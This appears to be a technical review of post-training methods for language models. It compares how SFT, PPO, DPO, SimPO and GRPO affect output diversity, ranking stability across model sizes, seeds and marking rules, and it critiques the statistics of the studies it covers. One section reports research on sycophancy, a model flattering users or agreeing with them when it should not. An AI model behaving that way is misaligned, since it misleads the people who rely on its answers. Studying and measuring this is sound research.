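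In head-to-head comparisons, PPO's win rate against supervised fine-tuning was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts. The gap did not show this difference.

A method can also have a good gap despite performing poorly. In Janiak and colleagues' Qwen2 results, supervised fine-tuning has the best factuality gaps of the four methods, −13 and −32 points, because it scored higher on the unfamiliar prompts than on the familiar ones. This could happen if its scores on familiar prompts were very low, or if the reference answers in the unfamiliar sets were weaker, since every score depends on the reference. The paper doesn't report the underlying factuality scores for Qwen2, so we can't tell from the gaps which method was the most accurate.

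Theoretical work also uses "generalisation" to mean how well a method does on new examples from the same source as the training data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a linear reward model and training data that cover the important features, the generalisation error is at most of order 1/√n for n examples, so quadrupling the data would halve that limit. Results of this kind don't predict which method will do best on a different kind of prompt.

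Kirk and colleagues' evidence for lower diversity is narrower than their headline claim. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries were much less diverse by EAD and Sentence-BERT, but the NLI measure showed no meaningful difference. The drop also appeared in five sizes of OPT, another Meta model family. Initial tests on instruction following found no meaningful differences, and the researchers suspect this is because the metrics suit short texts and PPO writes longer responses. Janiak and colleagues also studied instruction following, which may be why they found small differences.

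Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover diversity by strengthening the KL penalty, but performance and the diversity of responses to a single prompt both fell. This is evidence against relying on the penalty to preserve diversity, which Rafailov and colleagues hoped it would do.

### Later findings on diversity

Reward-based training may not be the only cause of lost diversity. The later paper *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the loss to supervised fine-tuning, because a model trained on a small, curated dataset can learn to follow the dominant patterns and neglect rarer ones.

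Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity after each stage of training in Olmo 3, whose developers released the intermediate versions. They tested 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks. Two training routes, Think and Instruct, used the same sequence of methods on different data. Think began with reasoning examples from two teacher models, while Instruct used a wider range of sources. A third route, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change in Sentence-BERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

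| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO seems to reduce diversity very little in the Think route and much more in the Instruct route, partly because the Think model had little diversity left by that stage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model and partly restored its diversity. But it does show that DPO doesn't cause the same loss in every pipeline.

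The metrics gave conflicting results here as well. The final Think model's stories scored 0.80 on EAD, up from the base model's 0.23, but their Sentence-BERT score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only different word sequences would have suggested that training made the stories far more varied. Both the Think and Instruct models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons on story writing. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity on that task but won only about half the time, and their training included no reward for creative writing.

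A model can produce sixteen different answers by making different mistakes, so some diversity is not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recalculated diversity using only correct responses. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit formatting instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of that fall came from the model making fewer kinds of error.

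The trade-off that Kirk and colleagues found may not be inevitable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds an incentive for novelty to the training objective and reports responses more diverse in both wording and meaning than those from ordinary reward-based training, at comparable quality. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning generalises well when the training prompts are varied and the demonstrations include step-by-step reasoning. PPO's advantage in generalisation in the 2023 study may therefore have depended partly on the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning.

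### Sycophancy and calibration

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO as ways to train models to reflect the views of particular social groups. It covers 52 combinations of model and group, with four factual and three social measures of sycophancy. The two methods scored lower than each other about equally often on the factual measures, but supervised fine-tuning more often had the lower score on the social ones.

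That win depends on treating every decrease as an improvement. Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced how much the models validated users' feelings and how indirectly they spoke. The researchers count these reductions as shifts away from the original model's behaviour, just as they would count increases. A developer who wants a less flattering model might welcome them, but one who wants to change the model's views and not its manner would see them as a side effect.

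A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that pre-trained models are often well calibrated and that reward-based training can damage their calibration. Factuality scores can't detect the damage, because two models that give the same answers get the same score, even if one is badly overconfident. Janiak and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains why raising the temperature didn't reduce factuality, but they did not measure the models' confidence.

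## Does the ranking hold for another model size, task or training run?

Developers often compare alignment methods on a small model, which takes less compute to train, and then use the best one on a larger model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether the ranking holds as model size changes. The single-author preprint covers about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

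Li started from the Instruct versions, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and trained them all on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The preference methods used pairs of the models' own responses to the 7,473 training problems, while supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's worked solutions.

Three of the eight methods in the main comparison, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are online variants of GRPO. SGRPO deliberately changes some parts of GRPO for stability, according to the documentation of oxRL, the study's software framework. It calculates its updates token by token, whereas GSPO and CISPO calculate theirs for whole responses. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly. A dash means the paper reports no such run.

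| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

At 1.5B, SGRPO leads with 58.0%, and SimPO beats only CISPO, whose training broke down. At 7B, SimPO leads with 85.8%. Among the five methods with results at both sizes, nine of the ten pairs change order. The exception is IPO and KTO, where IPO stays ahead. Li calls this a complete inversion, which is nearly right.

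The largest change is SimPO's move from 15.7 points behind supervised fine-tuning to 9.4 points ahead, and each score has a standard error of only 1 to 1.4 points. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B is much less certain, because it is only about 1.4 standard errors. SGRPO, the best method at 1.5B, is missing from the 3B and 7B comparisons because each of its runs needed two processors, so it is unclear whether it would also have won at 7B.

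### How the marking rule changes the winner

GSM8K's worked solutions end with four hash signs followed by the answer. Under strict matching, a response counts as correct only if the right number appears in that format. Flexible matching takes the last number in the response as the answer, with or without the hash signs. All the scores above use strict matching, but Li also reports flexible scores for some of the models.

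| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible matching, DPO is the best method at 7B and SimPO falls to fourth of five. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to exceptionally good formatting. But formatting alone can't explain the gap, because both rules accept a response that gives the correct answer in the right format and then stops. A strict score 4.9 points higher means that in at least 4.9% of all responses, the strict rule accepted the answer but the flexible rule extracted a wrong number. The most likely reason is that the model kept writing after it had answered.

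Flexible matching therefore underrates SimPO, just as strict matching underrates supervised fine-tuning. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO has 85.8%, DPO 85.0% and supervised fine-tuning 80.3%. Supervised fine-tuning still comes last, so it still loses its advantage at 7B. But SimPO's 0.8-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance, so these scores don't establish that SimPO is best.

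The marking rule matters even more at 3B. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy by about 7 points under strict matching but lowered it by 19 under flexible matching. A developer who looked only at the flexible scores would conclude that all three methods had damaged the model. The dip at 3B in the first table is mostly a formatting problem, because the untrained model usually gave the right number but in the wrong format. At 1.5B, scores under the two rules differ by at most 1.4 points, so formatting does not explain SimPO's low score there.

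Scores from different projects are hard to compare for the same reason. In verl's *Algorithm Baselines*, a results page for another open-source training library, the 0.5B Qwen model scores 36.4% on GSM8K before further training and 56.7% after PPO. Li's best 0.5B model scores 34.5% after training. The prompt and the marking rule can probably explain much of that gap. Strict marking is not unusual, though, and verl reports extracting only answers in the hash format for one of its own scores.

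### What else changed with model size?

Li trained all the weights of the models up to 3B but used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) at 7B. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, which needs much less memory. The inversion could therefore come from LoRA instead of model size.

To check, Li repeated three of the 3B runs with LoRA. Supervised fine-tuning scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without it, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. Li concludes that model size caused the inversion. The results make LoRA a less likely cause, but Li's hardware could not run the decisive comparison, which requires training all the weights of a 7B model. The 3B test is also weak, because formatting errors kept every score so low that an effect of LoRA on mathematical ability might not have shown up.

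Li also attributes the 68-point difference between DPO's 3B and 7B scores under LoRA to model size. The untrained models already differ by 65 points on the same test, so the comparison provides very little evidence about how DPO behaves at each size.

The comparison is also complicated because the 0.5B models answered without examples in the prompt, while the 1.5B and 7B models saw eight worked examples first. Li set SimPO's β to 0.1 throughout, whereas *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method, searched between 2.0 and 2.5. The poor results at small sizes may therefore partly reflect an unsuitable setting.

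### Does the order change again on MATH?

Li tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, and reports that the ranking inverted again. Supervised fine-tuning scored 27.04%, SimPO 26.72%, KTO 26.64%, SGRPO 26.58% and DPO 26.50%. SimPO rose from last on GSM8K to second, and SGRPO fell from first to fourth.

The order of the methods on MATH is best treated as noise. Their scores span 0.54 points, or 27 of the 5,000 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 0.63 points, and the difference between two scores has one of about 0.88 if we treat them as independent. With that error, two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.54 points more than half the time. The real standard error may be smaller because the models answered the same problems, but the gap between first and last would still be statistically significant only if those two models disagreed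 on fewer than about 190 problems.

The large differences on GSM8K did not carry over to MATH, where SGRPO's 19-point lead over SimPO disappeared. Li found the same on three tests of science questions and common sense. The trained models' averages were within 0.5 points of each other at 1.5B and within 0.7 points at 7B, and they were close to the untrained model's average at both sizes.

Li infers that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. That may be right, but every model in the study was trained on GSM8K, so the other tests measure only how well that training transfers. To find out whether the ranking depends on the training task, researchers would need to train models with each method on another task, such as MATH, code or conversation, and compare the results on that task.

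### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have proposed many modifications of DPO's loss. Li trained 1.5B-parameter models with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and compared every alternative with plain DPO on GSM8K. The table shows the two best alternatives, the two worst and two familiar ones from the middle of the ranking.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
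|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. With 19 comparisons, that threshold produces too many false alarms. If no alternative differed from DPO and the tests were independent, at least one comparison would still come out significant 62% of the time.

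The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, which keeps the probability of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performs worse. Li concludes that none of the modifications improves on plain DPO and that practitioners can safely use the original.

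The first half of that conclusion is too strong. ORPO did not meet the corrected threshold, but its mean was 4 points higher than DPO's. With the same correction, the interval runs from roughly 2 points worse than DPO to 10 points better, so ORPO could still be a large improvement. Four of the 19 p-values are also below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. At a 10% limit, ORPO and DPOP would count as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse. This correction suits a researcher choosing which methods to test again, while the stricter one is better for someone about to announce that a method beats DPO. Under either correction, all 19 comparisons still rely on the same five DPO runs. If those runs happened to go badly, every alternative looks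 better against DPO than it really is.

ORPO and DPOP may both have done well because they keep the correct solutions likely. ORPO's loss includes a supervised fine-tuning term and, according to the oxRL project page, DPOP prevents the probability of the preferred response from falling. Supervised fine-tuning alone was the best offline method at 1.5B. This pattern comes from looking at the results afterwards, so confirming it would take a new experiment.

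### How small a difference could the experiment detect?

Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, but the reported standard deviations do not support this. If an alternative varied as much between runs as plain DPO did, the test would detect a true 1-point difference about 10% of the time at the 5% level, and less than 1% of the time at the corrected level. The true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for the test to have 80% power after the correction.

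A standard formula gives the number of seeds each method needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, apply it to training runs:

n = 2 · ( (z₁ + z₂) · σ / Δ )²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The z values come from the normal distribution, with z₁ = 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. With σ = 2.27 and Δ = 1, each method needs about 81 seeds. The corrected threshold raises z₁ to 3.01 and the number of seeds per method to about 153.

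Li's experiment could therefore have found a modification far better than DPO, but it found none. It was very unlikely to find a modest improvement, so it can't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 point.

### Seeds that changed nothing

In most of Li's runs, a bug stopped the seed from having any effect. The component of PyTorch, the library oxRL is built on, that orders the training examples uses seed 0 unless the program supplies another, and Li's program did not. Runs of the same supervised or preference method therefore used the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

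Li found the fault, fixed it and retrained five methods at 1.5B. The table compares the original scores with those from the three new runs.

| Method | Original | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 |

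SGRPO's three runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6%, and even the worst beat the best run of supervised fine-tuning. Among the other methods, supervised fine-tuning comes first and SimPO last with every seed, but IPO and KTO swap places when the seed is 123. At this size, the top and bottom of the ranking hold from run to run, though these results cover only one set of test problems.

The original DPO and SimPO scores are each higher than all three of their reruns. With so few runs this may be chance, but something other than the seed could have changed between the two batches. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers who cannot reproduce a single-seed result to check for a changed library or script before they attribute the difference to the seed.

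Li did not retrain the 7B models. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for several of their scores, but the fault produced that figure, and each 7B score in effect comes from a single run. SimPO's three corrected runs at 1.5B span 4.2 points. If its 7B runs varied even half as much, another seed could eliminate its 2-point lead over DPO.

The 3B evidence is thin too. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 for DPO and suggests that training may be less stable at that size. That figure is half the gap between two runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. The usual estimate from two runs would be 2.84, and it would be extremely uncertain. The 16.45% also matches, to two decimal places, DPO's score from before the correction, and SimPO's 3B score matches its own earlier score just as closely. None of the 15 reruns at 1.5B matched its original score, so these two 3B results may come from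 runs done before the correction.

In the 20-method experiment, Li also reports that 12 of the methods ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the same fault. Yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. The evaluation always chose the most likely next token, so identical models should have given identical answers, as they did in the main comparison.

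Tiny numerical differences between processors might have changed some answers, although they evidently did not in the main comparison. Or the losses might come from runs before the correction and the accuracies from runs after it. If the variation arose during testing, the p-values don't measure how much training varies. Comparing the saved weights from two seeds would show whether the models were identical.

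### Larger studies and repeated runs

Li's study covers one model family, no larger than 7B parameters, trained on a single mathematics task with preference pairs that the models generated themselves. Training on human preferences about conversation could easily produce a different ranking. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

The nearest larger study, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), compared eight offline methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and on Mistral 7B, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. Four (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning their losses depend on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each response's score up or down separately.

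On general instructions, the eight methods barely differed at 3B, but at 8B every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. On Arena-Hard, an automated test with difficult prompts, the pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of their comparisons and the pointwise methods 13.5% to 17.3%. Only one of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four separates them this cleanly, which gives a p-value of 0.014. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B.

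Model size mattered here too, but the small model hid a difference between the methods instead of reversing it. Once the researchers had tuned SimPO, it also did well on the 3B model, winning 91.6% of its summarisation comparisons against human-written summaries, while DPO won 91.2%. This suggests that SimPO isn't generally weak at small sizes, but it doesn't refute the inversion, because the task and model family differ from Li's.

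Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods depends on how difficult the task is for the model. Pointwise losses keep changing the scores of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one neither kind of loss helps much, so a gap appears only at intermediate difficulty. If so, a larger model could widen the gap on one task and narrow it on another. They also tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where the pairwise methods matched or beat the pointwise ones.

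SimPO's strong result at 7B has some support. *SimPO*, written by the method's inventors, reports that the method beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, in all four tests with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the independent comparison at 8B, SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The amount of variation between repeated training runs differs widely from study to study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reason in Greek and ran one recipe with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The 7.7-point range was larger than any improvement they had measured by then from changing the data or training recipe.

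Variation was much smaller in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and at most about 0.5 at 32B. At 7B, the three training settings ranked in the same order for every seed.

A developer therefore can't use an error bar from someone else's study. Training the baseline several times before trying any alternative gives a direct estimate of the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that they should have done this first, because they had already built five new datasets to fix a drop in accuracy that was smaller than the difference between two seeds.

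## How much of a difference comes from tuning, data and implementation?

The name of a method leaves most of a training run unspecified. Developers still have to choose a learning rate, a batch size, a preference dataset and many details of the code, and these choices can change a score more than switching methods does. Two 2024 studies comparing PPO with DPO, the two most popular methods at the time, illustrate this.

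### Three changes to PPO

DPO was then producing many of the best results on academic tests, although companies had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two on dialogue and programming, using Llama models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. PPO beat DPO in every test after they made three changes to a basic version of it:

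- They normalised the advantages. An advantage estimates how much better a token turned out than the value function predicted, and normalising puts all the advantages in a batch on the same scale.
- They used much larger batches, with a default of 512 responses instead of 64.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of its weights.

Updating the reference model during training changes the training objective as well as the implementation. A KL penalty against a fixed reference model limits how far the policy drifts in total, whereas a penalty against a moving one mainly limits how fast it drifts.

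The table shows the results as each change was added. The dialogue score comes from a reward model not used in training. The other columns give the percentage of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved, with 5 attempts per problem on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
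| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

On APPS, basic PPO made the model much worse, but PPO with the three changes improved it. Without them, PPO would have scored below iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on the model's own newly labelled responses and scored 34.2% on the same problems. In dialogue, the changes hardly mattered because basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO, which scored 0.611.

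The largest gap was on CodeContests, in a stricter test that let the model write 1,000 programs per problem but submit only ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the fine-tuned model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system built for programming contests, had solved 16.4%.

Xu and colleagues' model could solve 15% of the problems before DPO training and none afterwards, when it wrote meaningless code, which suggests that the run failed. They had fixed DPO's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and tuned only its batch size. They trained PPO for up to 16 passes over the data and kept the version that did best on validation problems, but stopped DPO after one pass because its performance was deteriorating. The training programs also differed, since PPO used programs generated by the model being trained and DPO used programs from the dataset. The result is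 good evidence that DPO can fail badly in this setting, but not that a well-tuned version would.

Their safety experiments show how much the starting model and the data can matter. DPO's responses were safe 55.4% of the time and PPO's 99.5%. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing training pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, although the responses became less helpful. Together, these changes cut the gap with PPO from about 44 points to 4 without altering DPO's loss. Iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO, at 99.9%, but much less helpful.

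### Data against method

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separately varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts that the policy answers during PPO. They started from Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 across six test categories.

With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The two lowest averages came from training on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Training on the newer set of votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without those two datasets, the range is 56.2 to 61.0.

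The researchers then trained models with both PPO and DPO on five of the datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. Under DPO, the average difference between two of these five datasets was 2.9 points, about four times the gap between the methods. This is a fairer comparison than using the 9.5-point range across datasets, which would exaggerate the effect of data because a range tends to widen as researchers try more options.

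| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Replace one of the five datasets with another, using DPO | 2.9 on average, at most 6.3 |
| Replace DPO with PPO on the same data | +0.7 on average, at most +1.2 |
| Choose the preferred responses in one dataset by separate ratings of several qualities instead of one overall rating | +0.7 |
| Use a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one | +0.6 |
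| Generate PPO's responses in larger batches | −0.6 |

Choosing the preferred responses differently in one dataset, UltraFeedback, had about the same effect as switching to PPO. The paper also gives two averages for what it describes as the same PPO setup, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in the batch-size test. With that much unexplained variation, PPO's 0.7-point lead is uncertain, though its consistency supports it. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all five comparisons about 6% of the time.

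The averages also hide larger differences in individual categories. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, but nearly all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, where the gap was 12.1 points. On the other four datasets, the safety difference was at most 0.7 points in either direction.

Improving the reward model helped PPO training less than the reward model's own test results suggested. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger reward model raised the average score by 4.2 points over the smaller one, but after PPO training the gain was only 0.6 points. Using GSM8K's own questions as training prompts, with a large reward model, raised accuracy on that math test from 46% to 62%, but adding more math and coding prompts to a general mixture didn't improve the overall average.

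Ivison and colleagues also compared five implementations of PPO on eight details, such as how they initialise the value function and whether they normalise rewards. The only detail all five shared was normalising the advantages. The basic PPO in Xu and colleagues' ablation lacked this step, so part of the improvement they measured came from fixing an unusually weak baseline.

The two studies also got different results from large batches, which helped PPO in one and slightly hurt it in the other. This may be because Ivison and colleagues enlarged only the batch of responses that the policy generates at once and kept each update at 64 responses, so later updates used responses from an outdated policy. The larger batch cut training time from 60 hours to 12, and many developers would accept a loss of 0.6 points for that.

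### The same grid for every method

Spangher and colleagues tried to give every method an equal chance. They started every run from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and tried three values of each of three hyperparameters, which are settings developers choose before training. The hyperparameters were the learning rate (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵), the weight of the KL penalty (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3) and one setting specific to the method.

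The researchers used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless answers. A reward model with 2 billion parameters scored the responses in both. For summarisation, they also ran separate experiments in which the reward was a rule combining ROUGE with a length penalty. Trying three values for each of three settings gives 27 combinations, so testing 17 methods on all three pairings of task and reward would take about 1,400 runs. The researchers report more than 3,500 and don't explain the rest, some of which may be repeats.

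The researchers used reward and ROUGE to select the best runs from each sweep. They measured win rates only for the selected models, using a judge to compare them with the model before training. A run that users would have preferred could therefore drop out early because its reward was lower or its wording differed from the reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE is also circular for runs trained on the ROUGE-based rule, and the paper gives no win rates for those runs.

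The table shows selected win rates from the larger judge, which is right about 70% of the time.

| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

The paper describes IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently the best. The results support this for GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE. IPO barely beat the untrained model on the second task and came 13th of the 18 methods in the full table (the abstract mentions 17). It trailed DPO by 18 points, or nearly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Best-of-N cloning did well only on summarisation.

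Searching the same grid for every method doesn't guarantee that each is tuned equally well. The learning rate is 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the grid, in about two-thirds of the best settings that the researchers list, including those for DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE in all three experiments. When the best value is at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie outside it. The list also includes learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not in the stated grid, so the search was not quite the same for every method.

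For PPO, the method-specific setting in the sweep was the temperature at which it sampled responses during training. The sweep did not include batch size or a moving reference model, both of which had improved PPO's programming results in the 2024 study. PPO's low ranking may therefore reflect this particular implementation, and it doesn't contradict the earlier result that a carefully built PPO can beat DPO.

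These studies also used different versions of DPO. Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues mainly used fixed datasets, whereas Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, and their best DPO runs on summarisation had a β of 0. In the standard DPO loss, −log σ(βm), a β of 0 makes the loss constant, so their β must do something else. A developer who copied that value into an ordinary DPO program would find that the model learned nothing.

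### Similar at their best settings

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues looked beyond each method's best run in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024; NAACL Findings 2025). They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens. They used safety preferences from one dataset for training and prompts from another for testing, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. These are the results at each method's best settings, calculated from the percentage differences in the paper.

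| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Mean length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

The three methods reached nearly the same reward, but DPO's responses were longer and its policy had drifted further. SimPO doesn't use a reference model to limit drift, yet its policy drifted less than DPO's here.

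The methods differed more when they weren't using their best settings. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model, while SimPO and LN-DPO gave good results with more of the settings tested. The researchers also compared each method's 75th-percentile run, which is better than three-quarters of that method's runs. DPO's win rate against SimPO was 47.5% when comparing their best runs and 44.3% when comparing their 75th-percentile runs. The researchers recommend SimPO as a starting point because it is less sensitive to its settings.

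The design of the grids may explain part of this. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, but SimPO's ranged only from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range is likely to include more bad values, which makes a method look more sensitive than a narrow search around a good value would. SimPO also has a second setting, γ, so it had 24 combinations of its own settings while DPO had five, which gave SimPO more chances to produce an exceptionally good run.

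LN-DPO's advantage may depend on the data. *SimPO* reports that normalising for length clearly improved DPO in only one of the settings tested, where the preference data strongly favoured long responses. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 processor-hours on one model and one pair of datasets, so they could not check whether the pattern held elsewhere.

### The best run, the median run and the best of k

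A method's best run estimates what it can achieve after an extensive search, but the score also depends on how many settings the researchers tried. If two methods' scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of 5 runs of one would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 runs of the other would average 1.9. For this reason, *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) rejects comparing methods by their best single run.

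The median run shows what a developer could expect from one setting picked at random from the same grid. It is a poor guide to results after careful tuning, and it changes if someone adds bad settings to the grid. Results from a single default setting, such as Li's with oxRL, show what a developer could expect without any tuning, and they depend on how well the default suits each method.

Most developers can afford a few tries, so they need the expected best score after k tries. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate it from runs that researchers already have. Sort the scores of B runs from lowest to highest, x₁ to x_B, and calculate:

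E(k) = Σ xᵢ · [ (i/B)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/B)ᵏ ]

The sum runs from i = 1 to B. The term (i/B)ᵏ is the probability that k random draws from the B runs all have rank i or lower. Subtracting the corresponding probability for rank i − 1 gives the probability that xᵢ is the best of the k draws, so the formula is a weighted average of the scores.

Suppose method A scores 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 with five random settings, and method B scores 40, 50, 58, 61 and 66. To find each method's expected best score from k = 2 random draws with replacement, we weight its scores, from lowest to highest, by 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%.

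| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 62 | 66 |
| Median run | 60 | 58 |
| Expected best after 1 try | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| Expected best after 2 tries | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Expected best after 3 tries | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| Expected best after 5 tries | 61.6 | 64.0 |

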